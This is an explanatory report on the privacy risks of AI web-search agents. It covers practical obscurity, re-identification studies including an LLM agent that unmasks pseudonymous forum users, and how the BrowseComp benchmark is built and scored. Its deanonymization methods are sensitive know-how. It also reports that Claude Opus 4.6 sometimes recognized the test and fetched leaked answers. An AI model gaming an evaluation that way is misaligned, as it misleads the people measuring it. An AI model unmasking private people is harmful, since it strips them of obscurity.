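# Dual-use risks of AI agents that search the web for hard-to-find information

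## Search agents and the protection that obscurity gives

A search agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that searches the web, reads the results and chooses what to look for next until it answers or stops without an answer. AI companies sell them under names like "deep research", and people use them to compare products, survey scientific literature and check facts. The best agents find facts that few people could locate. Developers measure this ability with sets of difficult questions such as BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in April 2025.

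An agent that can find an obscure fact about a film or a battle can also find one about a private person, such as where they live, what they post under another name, or who they used to work for. Much of this information is already public, but the time and money needed to find it have kept it from most people.

### How a search agent works

Suppose a user wants the name of a mountain hut that was founded by a schoolteacher, burned down in the 1930s and later gave its name to a cheese. Perhaps no single page mentions all three facts. The agent splits the question into conditions it can check separately and starts with the one likely to leave the fewest candidates. Here that is the cheese, because few huts have one named after them. The agent writes a query, opens some of the pages it gets back and reads them.

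Say a dairy's website mentions a hut. The agent now has a guess, and it can search for words that were not in the question, such as the hut's name and its valley. If it then finds a local history that names a priest as the founder, it drops that hut and looks for another. If it finds no such conflict, it checks the hut against every condition, preferably on pages other than the one where it found the hut. It stops when it has found support for all the conditions, when it has used up its allotted steps, or when further searching looks hopeless.

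*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses the same loop to identify people. The agent starts from a description of an unnamed person, searches the web for candidates and tests each against the description.

A single search-engine query covers only a small part of this. The engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the user has to read them, reject the bad leads and think of better search terms. An agent does that work itself, so each query can depend on what it read after the previous one.

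A language model without web access answers from what it learned in training, while a search agent can also read pages published since. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes two separate privacy problems. A model can repeat personal details from its training text, or it can gather scattered public details by searching. As an example of the second, the paper shows OpenAI's deep research tool finding the name of someone's pet cat in a comment inside a web page's code. Pets' names are often answers to password-recovery questions, so a thief could use even this trivial detail. Deleting the person from the training data would not have prevented this, because the agent could still open the page.

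Researchers have given little attention to the privacy risk of AI agents gathering scattered facts. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or with protecting chats from direct leaks. The remaining 8% covered the gathering of scattered facts and two other problems.

### Terms for uses and for scores

A *dual-use* technology can be used for both helpful and harmful ends. A search agent that helps old classmates find each other can also help a stalker find the town a victim has moved to.

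*Open-source intelligence* (OSINT) is investigation that uses only publicly available sources. *The AI Spy*, in Communications of the ACM, lists company records, maps, flight data, satellite images and social media posts among them. Volunteers calling themselves Sedition Hunters used OSINT to help the FBI identify people who took part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

*Doxxing* means publishing someone's identity, address or other private details without consent, as when an angry reader posts a pseudonymous blogger's real name and street. An open-source intelligence (OSINT) investigator and a doxxer may run identical searches. They differ in whom they look for and what they do with the answer, but an agent often can't observe either of these.

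Scores for search agents rest on counts of right answers, wrong answers and silences. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. They stripped the names and links from summaries of these users' posts and asked an agent who each person was. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for 86. (The published counts add up to 337.)

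- *Precision* is the share of stated answers that are right: 226 of 251, or 90%.
- *Recall* is the share of all targets that the agent finds correctly: 226 of 338, or 67%.
- *Abstention* is the choice to give no answer, which the agent made for about a quarter of the targets.

Abstaining protects precision. If the agent had guessed at those 86 people and been wrong every time, its precision would have fallen to 67% with no change in recall. This matters to bystanders because each wrong answer ties a stranger to someone else's posts.

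### Practical obscurity and aggregation

Before courts put their files online, a curious neighbor had to visit the courthouse and ask a clerk for them. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Public Records on the Internet* notes that many commentators call the resulting protection *practical obscurity*, meaning that public facts about a person stay private in practice because they are scattered and hard to collect. The people in those files mostly had no choice about providing their details.

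The phrase gained legal standing in the United States through a dispute over "rap sheets", the criminal histories that the FBI compiles from records sent in by police and other agencies. A CBS reporter and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked for the rap sheets of four members of a family whose company a state commission had described as dominated by organized crime. The FBI released three of the files after their subjects died and withheld the fourth. The requesters argued that arrests and convictions are public events, so a summary of them could hardly invade anyone's privacy. An appeals court largely agreed.

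The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The Court reasoned that nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for the facts if they had been freely available. It saw a vast difference between records that could be found only by "a diligent search of courthouse files, county archives, and local police stations" across the country and a computerized summary in one place. It noted that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though the individual events were on public record. The Court also considered how long the information would last, since the FBI normally kept a rap sheet until its subject turned 80 and a computer could preserve information that everyone would otherwise have forgotten.

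This reasoning rests on *aggregation*, the combining of facts that are harmless alone into a picture that reveals something private. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a compilation's power over privacy "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within". An arrest in one county at 19 and a dismissed charge in another at 30 may each mean little to the people who remember them, but listed on one page they look like evidence of the person's character.

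The ruling also restricted public access to government records. The Court held that the Freedom of Information Act exists to show what the government is doing, and that a private citizen's rap sheet shows little of that. It therefore let agencies withhold such files as a class, without weighing each case. Justices Blackmun and Brennan agreed with the result but objected to a rule so broad that it would cover even candidates for public office. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says federal agencies have used the decision ever since to cripple press access to many records that name individuals.

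The ruling also left the original records open to anyone willing to travel to the courthouses that held them, so the protection came largely from the effort of making the trip.

Twenty-five years later, in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a search engine, which produces a new compilation whenever someone types a name. A Spanish man had complained that a Google search on his name led to two newspaper pages from 1998. The pages announced a property auction to recover social security debts that he said he had settled years before. Spain's data protection agency upheld his complaint against Google but let the newspaper keep the pages, because a ministry had ordered the notice to attract bidders.

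Google argued that it did not distinguish personal data from the other content it indexed, and that complaints should go to the publisher. The CJEU rejected both arguments. Searching for a name gives any user a "structured overview" of what the internet holds about that person, which they can use to build a profile. Without the search engine, those facts "could not have been interconnected or could have been only with great difficulty". Listing a page under a person's name can therefore intrude on their privacy more than the page itself does.

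The court held that a search engine must, on request, remove links from the results for a person's name if the information has become inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. This applies even if the information is true and the page remains lawfully online. The public's interest in the information can outweigh the right to removal, especially if the person plays a role in public life.

Delisting restores some of the protection of obscurity, because the page stays online but a search for the person's name no longer returns it. It covers only searches on a name, so a search agent can still reach the page by searching for a place, an employer or an event. Unlike a search engine, the agent also reads the pages and can write a profile of the person itself.

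### How few facts single a person out

The protection that obscurity gives someone depends on how many facts a searcher needs to identify them. Research from well before today's language models put that number surprisingly low.

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of the US population (216 million of 248 million people) likely had a unique combination of five-digit zip code, date of birth and gender. The share fell to 53% when the zip code was replaced with the town, and to 18% when it was replaced with the county.

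Her example of Cambridge, Massachusetts, shows why the numbers are so high. Two genders, five zip codes and 100 years of birth dates make 2 × 5 × 36,500 = 365,000 combinations, but the city had only 54,805 registered voters. If every combination were equally likely, each voter would have about an 86% chance of having a unique one. The actual figure is lower because ages and addresses cluster.

To name a person whose combination of facts is unique, a searcher needs a second list that links names to the same facts. Sweeney bought one such list, the Cambridge voter roll, for twenty dollars. Many states were collecting hospital records, and often distributing them, with names removed but those three facts left in. Matching the two lists could therefore link a diagnosis to a voter.

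Later checks produced lower figures. Golle repeated the estimate on the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%. Sweeney's own team then tried to identify volunteers in a genetics project. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), the team named 241 of the roughly 579 volunteers who had supplied all three facts, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of those names, allowing for nicknames. In the terms used for search agents, the team's precision was very high and its recall was middling.

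Facts other than demographic ones can also identify people in data released without names. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) examined how much an outsider would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their algorithm scored how well each record matched the ratings the outsider knew. It gave more weight to rarely rated films, because a match on an obscure documentary rules out far more subscribers than a match on a blockbuster. It reported a match only if the best record's score was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the second-best.

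Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the eight were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68% of records.

Those percentages assume that the outsider already has the ratings. To test whether an outsider could get real ones, Narayanan and Shmatikov took the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website, and looked for the same people in the Netflix data. They found two apparent matches, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidates. They could not confirm either match and called the exercise a proof of concept. One of the two Netflix histories let them guess at political and religious views that the person's public ratings did not reveal.

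People's movements can also identify them. A 2013 study led by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a phone dataset. Critics objected that such a small dataset exaggerates the risk, and one estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique among some 20 million. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) traced the 1% to an assumption that everyone who is not unique matches exactly one other person, which gives the lowest possible estimate.

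Their own model gives 93% for a population of 60 million, but they could prove only that the figure is at least 22%, so most of it depends on the model. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports a lower result from phone records in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, where four points single out nearly 75% of people.

### The price of a search

Pseudonymous accounts mostly remained unidentified despite these discoveries. Lermen and colleagues explain that the attacks needed either structured data that a program could match or long work by skilled investigators, who saved it for valuable targets. A language model can read a decade of unstructured forum comments, pick out stray remarks about a job or a home town, and search for the person who wrote them.

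In the experiments, the agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile and finished in minutes what could take a person hours. A good investigator would have noticed the same clues, so the agent mainly lowered the price. The Hacker News users in the experiments were easier to find than most people who write under a pseudonym because they had once linked their real names. A more careful writer may still be expensive to trace. But most people never had to be careful, because nobody would have paid an investigator to look for them. If the cost of searching kept them obscure, they may lose that protection as the cost falls.

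## How BrowseComp builds questions with hard-to-find answers

To measure how well a search agent finds obscure facts, a tester needs hard questions with known answers. Starting from a hard question is awkward because the tester has to solve it first. The people who wrote BrowseComp's 1,266 questions for OpenAI worked backwards, starting from a fact and building a question around it.

*LakeQA* (2026), which introduces a later test of AI search, describes how a BrowseComp question writer takes a known fact as the answer and adds conditions until no other fact meets them all. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, the aim was for the facts to be "hard to find but easy to verify".

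### How the clues combine

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bathys*, train search agents on questions of this type and give a simple example. It asks for the release year of a film and identifies three of its actors only by their roles in other films: Ivan Locke in *Locke*, Winston Churchill in *Darkest Hour* and Charlie Croker in *The Italian Job* (1969).

The clues lead to Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine. Any two of them appeared together in several films, released in different years, so two clues can't settle the answer. Only *The Dark Knight Rises*, from 2012, features all three. For their own questions, the researchers also require every pair of clues to leave at least two possible answers, so a solver can't skip a clue.

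Clues can also form a chain, in which the solver needs the answer to one clue before looking for the next. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean test modeled on BrowseComp, contains 160 chained questions and 140 whose clues intersect. Many questions combine the two structures. In the film example, the solver has to identify the actor who played each role before comparing the lists of films.

BrowseComp's own clues are often vaguer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a version of the test with a fixed set of documents, analyzes a question that asks for the title of a research publication. The publication appeared before June 2023 and mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. One of its three authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal, and another holds a PhD. The answer is a publication about bread. The PhD clue rules out very little because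 so many researchers have one. West Bengal is the only name a solver could search for, and the state has many assistant professors.

### A worked example

Suppose a writer picks a paper about lakes and describes it with four clues.

| Clue | Share of papers it keeps | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| It is about lake ecology and came out in the 2010s | (starting point) | 20,000 |
| Its title is a question | 1 in 10 | 2,000 |
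| The journal later printed a correction to it | 1 in 20 | 100 |
| Its acknowledgments thank a ferry company | 1 in 100 | 1 |

A solver can get a list of the 20,000 titles from a library database and pick out the 2,000 that are questions. If the database can't filter by corrections or acknowledgments, the solver must open those papers one at a time, and will open about 1,000 on average before reaching the right one. Someone who already has a candidate paper needs only four lookups: its subject and date, its title, the journal's corrections and its acknowledgments.

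The gap between how hard an answer is to find and how easy it is to check depends on which clues a search engine can match. If an engine had indexed the full text of the papers, a query about lakes and ferries might find the answer in seconds. A careful question writer would therefore change "a ferry company" to "a transport business", which is just as easy to check but much harder to search for.

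The same arithmetic explains why a zip code, date of birth and gender singled out most Americans in Sweeney's census study.

### What a question had to pass

The writers had to meet several conditions before a question entered the test. As InfoQ reports them:

- The answer had to be short, beyond dispute and unlikely to change over time.
- OpenAI's models of the day had to fail. The writers tried GPT-4o with and without web browsing, the o1 model and an early version of deep research.
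- The answer could not appear on the first page of results for any of five different Google searches.
- Most people should need more than ten minutes to find it.

The ten-minute condition seems to have been partly a goal and partly a check. InfoQ describes it as the writers' aim, and *LakeQA* adds that they revised a question if another person found the answer in that time.

BrowseComp's question writers kept only questions that GPT-4o and o1 had failed, so these two models were bound to score badly at launch. Their low scores are therefore weaker evidence of how hard the questions are than the results of people or later models.

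### How answers are graded

A language model grades the answers. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) reuses OpenAI's grading instructions for a Chinese version of the test and prints them in full. The grader gets the question, the agent's response and the reference answer. It extracts the agent's final answer, or writes "None" if there isn't one, and marks it correct if it matches the reference or, for numbers, falls within a small margin. The grader must not attempt the problem itself or argue for any other answer.

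This takes little work, because comparing two short phrases requires no searching, but it also means that the grader repeats any mistake in the reference answer. While testing their Bathys agents, Chen and colleagues found two people's names misspelled in BrowseComp's reference answers. A program that required identical text would fail an agent for spelling those names correctly. Their grader accepted the right spellings, but they warn that grading with a language model also introduces some uncertainty.

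Agents also have to state their confidence in each answer, from 0% to 100%. Testers use this to calculate a *calibration error*, which measures how far an agent's confidence is from its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues sort the answers into five bands by confidence. For each band, they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the five differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. An agent that always claims 90% confidence and is right 30% of the time has an error of 60 percentage points.

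### How people did

According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, OpenAI also had experienced trainers attempt 1,255 of the questions. They solved 29.2% within two hours, and 86.4% of those solutions matched the reference answer.

That works out to about 317 matching answers, 50 that differed and 888 questions without a solution. In the terms used for search agents, the trainers had a precision of 86% (about 317 of the 367 answers they gave) and a recall of 25% (about 317 of all 1,255 questions).

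*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which introduces a test built on recent facts, reports that a second group of people did about as well on BrowseComp a year later. They solved 30% of the questions they attempted, using only web search, and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. To qualify as question writers for the new test, candidates had to try ten BrowseComp questions and answer at least two correctly.

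Two hours has become a common time limit for measuring human performance. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), another successor, also records whether its human solvers succeed within that time. These results are a poor measure of the most that people can do, because an investigator with a week and a good library might solve many of the questions that the trainers abandoned.

### When a second answer fits

The inverted method guarantees that the writer's answer fits the clues, but other answers may fit them too. In the lake example, suppose the last three clues matched papers at random at the rates in the table. Each of the other 19,999 papers would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of matching all three, and the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. Another clue that matched 1 paper in 100 would cut that risk to about 1%. But a real writer would know only rough rates, such as one paper in 100 thanking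 a ferry company, and still couldn't be sure the answer was unique without checking thousands of papers.

One BrowseComp question asks for an actor born in the 1950s whose father was born in the 1920s and married in the 1940s. The actor went to a school founded in the 1940s, married between 1975 and 1985 and had two children as of 2023. The reference answer is Rishi Kapoor. While testing Bathys, Chen and colleagues noticed that Matthew Modine also fits, because he attended an acting studio founded in 1949 and the question doesn't specify the type of school. They counted both names as correct, although a grader following OpenAI's instructions exactly would mark Modine wrong.

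This hardly matters for a film quiz, but someone could put together a similar list of ordinary family facts about a private person. An agent could then find somebody who meets every condition but is the wrong person.

Shared names cause a related error. For BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues had students check the evidence behind each question. One question asked for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the question's writer had merged two people with the same name, one who wrote the book and another who returned to acting. The team also removed 13 questions because the expected answer was ambiguous or more than one answer was valid. One of these asked for the username behind a story on an internet forum, and the story credited three usernames.

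Some faults survived that check. *FineVerify* (2026) reports 10 faulty questions in a sample of 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, or 5%. Some contained an inconsistency and others had more than one valid answer. A model flagged suspicious questions and two reviewers had to agree on each, so the count excludes any faults the model missed. This error rate matters little when one agent scores 30% and another 60%, but it matters more near the top of the scale, where a few points separate the best agents and some answers marked wrong may be correct.

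An earlier OpenAI test, SimpleQA, had a stronger safeguard. A second person answered every question without seeing the first person's answer, and OpenAI dropped any question on which the two disagreed (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). That works for questions most people can look up, but it would have removed most of BrowseComp, since the trainers found no answer to about 70% of the questions they tried.

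### Artificial clues and guaranteed answers

BrowseComp's questions are not much like what people usually ask a search agent. One involves finding a publication whose three authors include an assistant professor from West Bengal. The question writers chose topics that interested them. OpenAI acknowledges the difference and, in a passage quoted by InfoQ, compares BrowseComp to programming contests, which it calls "an incomplete but useful benchmark for coding agents". Contest problems differ from daily programming but test a skill it requires. BrowseComp similarly tests whether an agent can keep searching and think of new approaches when the first ones fail.

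The clues are also unusually reliable, because the question writer knew the answer and chose facts about it that were meant to be true and possible to confirm online. Someone trying to identify the author of an anonymous post has whatever the author happened to mention, some of which may be out of date, exaggerated or deliberately false. An agent that treats every clue as a firm condition could do well on BrowseComp but reject the right person in a real search because of one false detail. Real clues can be easier to use, though, because nobody has made them vague to hinder searching. For example, a forum user may name their employer.

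Easy checking also helps an agent that can guess the answer from its training, because it can skip the long search and just look up whether the guess is right. *LiveBrowseComp* found that one model could answer 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions without web access when given four attempts at each.

Finally, every BrowseComp question has an answer, so an agent that has searched for an hour and found nothing still has reason to keep going. Outside the test, the fact it is looking for may never have reached the web, or the person may have left no trace. Older tests did include questions without answers. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions had no answer in the text, and described how human readers could mark a question as unanswerable.

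BrowseComp's main score counts "None" as a wrong answer, so an agent that names its best candidate, even with a 1% chance of being right, can expect a slightly higher score than one that abstains. The 888 questions that the trainers left unsolved count the same as 888 wrong answers, although in a search for a person, only the wrong answers would misidentify someone.

The calibration error only partly offsets this. It favors an agent that guesses and states low confidence, but it doesn't favor giving no answer. The grader is instructed to record 100% confidence when a response states none. If it follows this literally, it will record an agent that replies only that it found nothing as wrong and completely certain.

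### BrowseComp-ZH, the Chinese version

Zhou and colleagues rebuilt BrowseComp for the Chinese web in April 2025, the same month OpenAI published the original. They chose not to translate the English questions. Film questions, for example, often assume a site like IMDb, which has no close equivalent on the Chinese web. Translation can also turn a subtle clue into a keyword match. Chinese-language information is scattered across separate platforms that use inconsistent names, and search engines often index specialized pages badly.

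Ten writers with master's or doctoral degrees started with facts in 11 fields, including film, medicine, law and video games, and worked backwards to write the questions. The answer to one question is a type of painting. The clues are that it arose in the Yuan dynasty and became popular in the late Qing, that according to legend a famous painter invented it after drinking, and that a province put it on its heritage list between 2010 and 2015.

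The writers tried three sets of keywords on each of Baidu, Bing and Google, and changed the question if the answer appeared on the first page of results for any search. They also made a question harder if GPT-4o and DeepSeek, both with web search, consistently found the answer with little effort. This produced 480 questions.

Two further checks removed 191 questions. First, the writers tried to solve each other's questions with search engines alone. They dropped the 76 they solved within ten minutes, leaving 404. The team then gave these to several of the strongest AI systems and examined the answers that differed from the writer's. It rejected 115 questions because another answer also met all the conditions, which left 289 in the final test.

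Those 115 rejections are 28% of the questions that had passed every earlier check. In each case, expert writers trying to make the answer unique had missed another valid one. The AI systems helped by suggesting answers the writers hadn't considered. The method can't find a second answer that none of the systems proposed, and Zhou and colleagues accept that they can't fully guarantee uniqueness. They add that a correct answer can become wrong as the web changes.

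They tested more than 20 models and search products. OpenAI's deep research had the best launch score, 42.9%, and many systems scored below 10%. Products that searched repeatedly, using earlier results to plan the next query, did better than those that searched once:

| Product | Searches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | repeated | 42.9% |
| Doubao (deep search) | repeated | 26.0% |
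| Perplexity (research) | repeated | 22.6% |
| Yuanbao | once | 12.2% |
| Kimi | once | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek (deep think) | once | 7.6% |

The products also run on different models, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from repeated searching. One comparison suggests that a single search can lower a model's score. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 23.2% without web search but only 7.6% with it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that unreliable pages led the model to abandon correct answers.

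Deep research also had the lowest calibration error, at 9%, while most of the others were above 50%. This may matter as much as the higher score to anyone deciding whether to act on an answer. A user could use deep research's stated confidence to set aside its doubtful answers, but most of the other models reported high confidence whether they were right or wrong.

The launch scores are now well out of date. In May 2026, *LiveBrowseComp* reported that ByteDance's Seed 2.0 scored 79.2% on the Chinese test. Another model, Kimi K2.6, solved 62% of the questions without web access when given four attempts at each, so a high score on this test no longer requires much searching.

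## What BrowseComp scores show about the models

In April 2025, most of OpenAI's models answered few BrowseComp questions correctly. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard, which links scores to developers' announcements, lists the launch figures. GPT-4o got 0.6% of the questions right without web access and 1.9% with it. The o1 model, which works through a problem at length before answering, got 9.9% without web access, even though the question writers had looked for questions it would fail. Deep Research, an agent that OpenAI said it had trained on similar tasks, got 51.5%.

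Web access alone raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.3 percentage points, or about 16 of the 1,266 questions. Deep Research also had web access, but it kept searching and changed its approach when a lead failed.

Ten months later the best scores were above 80%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report of test results published with the model, reports 83.73% for one agent and 86.57% for several agents working together. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro passed 90% in April 2026, a year after BrowseComp appeared.

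The newest scores are close together. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 91.5% for that model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports 90.8%. The highest score on another leaderboard, LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*, is 92.1% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, reported in October by its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. Groups of agents have scored slightly higher, with Claude Mythos 5 reaching 93.3% according to Anthropic's system card for that model, as cited by the trade magazine R&D World (2026).

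| Date | System | Score | With several agents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o with browsing | 1.9% | | Steel.dev |
| April 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% | | Steel.dev |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% | | Steel.dev |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% | | Steel.dev |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | R&D World |
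| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% | Steel.dev |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 91.2% | | Steel.dev |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | 93.6% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1% | | LLM Reference |

Google's best entry on Steel.dev's October 2026 leaderboard is older and lower, at 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. By July 2026, people outside the large companies could therefore run a model that scored about as well as the best closed ones.

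The order of the top few models means little. If the 1,266 questions are a sample of the questions the writers might have produced, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Developers also choose their own settings. OpenAI reports each model's best result at any effort level, and Anthropic switched off Opus 4.6's extended reasoning because the model scored higher without it. Even so, different companies' figures for the same model mostly agree. For example, Anthropic reports 87.4% for Claude Fable 5, and Steel.dev lists 88.0% from another developer, Thinking Machines.

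### Better models and longer searches

A BrowseComp score depends on the model, how much searching the developer allows and how the developer organizes the work. To isolate the model's contribution, a tester has to keep the amount of work the same. Anthropic did this by comparing two successive models at the same average number of tokens per question, where tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5.

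That is a large gain for one new version, and later models also became more efficient. According to Steel.dev, Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% in April 2026, three points more than Opus 4.6, with about a fifth of the tokens. But scores did not rise with every release. Claude Opus 4.7, also from April, scored 79.3%, lower than Opus 4.6.

Comparing models that use the same number of tokens doesn't show why the newer one does better. It may reason better, have been trained on more questions of this type, or have retained more facts from training and so need less searching.

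Longer searches raise scores only for some models and some questions. Anthropic raised the limit on each question from one million tokens to ten million, roughly the length of 75 long novels. Most searches ended well before the limit, but the higher limit helped substantially on very hard questions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 improved, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Sonnet 4.5 may have kept repeating searches that had already failed.

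Parallel, which sells web research services to software developers, has published results from running four versions of its agent on the same 100 BrowseComp questions. Going by their names, each version does about twice as much work as the one before. Steel.dev lists the scores as 45%, 51%, 56% and 58%. The last doubling gained only two questions, so the benefit of extra searching may have been shrinking, though 100 questions are too few to be sure.

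### Keeping track of a long search

The most text a model can read at once is its *context window*, which is about a million tokens for the largest models. A search of ten million tokens doesn't fit, so whenever the window fills, the agent has to drop some of the text before it can continue.

Anthropic's solution is *compaction*. Whenever Opus 4.6's search history reached 50,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary and continued from that. A cruder method, "discard-all", deletes the history, and the agent continues with a fresh context window.

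The choice of method can affect a BrowseComp score as much as a new model does. The figures below come from Steel.dev and, for Kimi K3, from its October 2026 leaderboard.

| Model | First method | Second method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | standard run: 52.0% | managed history: 67.5% | 15.5 points |
| Qwen3.5 | simple folding of the history: 69.0% | discard-all: 78.6% | 9.6 points |
| Kimi K3 | full million-token window, no management: 90.4% | compaction at 300,000 tokens: 91.2% | 0.8 points |

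Qwen3.5 did better when it discarded its history than when it kept a condensed version, possibly because a condensed history preserves the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly ruled out the right person early on, a summary would carry that judgment forward, while a fresh start would let it reconsider.

Kimi K3 gained much less from managing the history than GLM-4.7 did, partly because it missed few questions to begin with. But it also gained less as a share of its misses, since managing the history removed about a third of GLM-4.7's and only a twelfth of Kimi K3's. Kimi K3 has a million-token context window, so it can finish most searches before the window fills.

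### Repeated attempts and a vote

A developer can also run an agent several times on the same question and submit the most common answer. Whether this helps depends on what kind of mistakes the agent makes.

Suppose an agent finds the right answer in 40% of its attempts and each of its wrong answers is different. In five attempts, the right answer wins the vote if it appears at least twice, which happens 66% of the time. Now suppose that every failed attempt gives the same plausible wrong answer. The right answer then needs three of the five votes and gets them only 32% of the time, so voting is less accurate than a single attempt.

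Many failed searches on BrowseComp end in unrelated guesses, but on some questions a second person or paper fits nearly all the clues, and separate attempts are likely to make the same mistake. The attempts also use the same model and often read the same pages, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems.

Voting also can't produce an answer that none of the attempts found. On WebArena, a test of using websites, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 completed 68.0% of the tasks on a single try and 74.0% at least once in five tries. Even a perfect method of choosing among those five tries would have gained only six points.

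### Several agents at once

Agents working as a group can share what they find during the search. In Anthropic's setup for Opus 4.6, a coordinating agent without web access split the question into tasks and gave them to other agents, which searched and reported back. The group scored 2.84 points higher than the best single agent. The two setups also had different token limits and reasoning settings, so the number of agents may not explain the whole gain.

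Anthropic tested Opus 5 in teams of five and ten agents with the same tools. Every agent saw the full question and could message the others, and one submitted the answer. The team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 points more than the best single agent in the same series of runs. Anthropic used a pre-release version of Opus 5 for the series and considers the results useful only for comparing setups, so the 93.6% is not strictly comparable with the model's main score of 90.8%.

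Each agent in the team could use up to a million tokens, so ten agents had the same total limit as one agent allowed ten million. The gain therefore can't come simply from a higher limit. A team can follow ten leads separately, while a single agent that picks a bad lead has to exhaust it before trying another.

The larger benefit was speed. The team of five agents was 5.6 times as fast as the single agent, and the team of ten was 5.9 times as fast. Anthropic calculated these times from token counts and the measured delay of each tool, to exclude differences in server load. Going from five agents to ten saved little more time, and the cost rose with the number of agents.

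Other models gained between about two and five points from working in groups:

- GPT-5.6 Sol went from 90.4% to 92.2% with four agents, according to Steel.dev.
- Claude Opus 4.8 went from 84.3% to 88.5%, according to R&D World.
- Claude Mythos 5 went from 88.0% to 93.3%, also according to R&D World.

All these gains are smaller than the 20 points by which Opus 4.6 beat its predecessor. In the published figures, better models account for more of the rise in scores since 2025 than groups of agents do.

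### Leaked answers and the Opus 4.6 corrections

*Contamination* happens when a test's answers leak into a model's training data or into pages that the model can find during the test. BrowseComp is especially exposed to the second kind because the agents taking it search the open web, where people discuss the test. An agent that reads a leaked answer scores higher without showing that it could have found the fact without the leak.

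Anthropic checks for this by examining the record of each run. In March 2026, a month after releasing Opus 4.6, it applied an improved detection system to the BrowseComp results and found cases the original had missed. The model sometimes recognized the test and obtained the answers to it.

Anthropic corrected the two scores differently. In the single-agent run, the new system flagged three more answers. Anthropic marked all three wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

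In the run with several agents, the system flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaking sources and reran those questions. The agents still answered 8 of the 11 correctly, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

The second method is fairer to the model. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have fallen by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. The 8 correct answers on the second run show that an agent may read a leaked answer to a question it could have solved anyway. Still, 11 questions are too few to give a reliable rate, and the second run gave the agents another attempt at them.

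Corrections of this size hardly affect the rise from 51.5% to above 90%, but they could change the order of the leading models, since GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are only 0.3 points, or about four questions, apart. For Opus 5, Anthropic again scanned the BrowseComp runs with several agents and counted every flagged answer as wrong.

These checks can't detect an answer that a model remembers from training, because the model doesn't need to open a leaking page. The risk grows as a test ages. Opus 4.6 was trained on public web pages up to May 2025, a month after BrowseComp appeared, while Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026. BrowseComp includes a "canary", a distinctive string of text that developers can search for to keep the test out of their training data, but this works only on copies that still contain the string.

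A model can also know the facts behind a question without having seen the test. *LiveBrowseComp*'s trial without web access suggests this may affect far more answers than the few leaks Anthropic caught.

### What a score above 90% establishes

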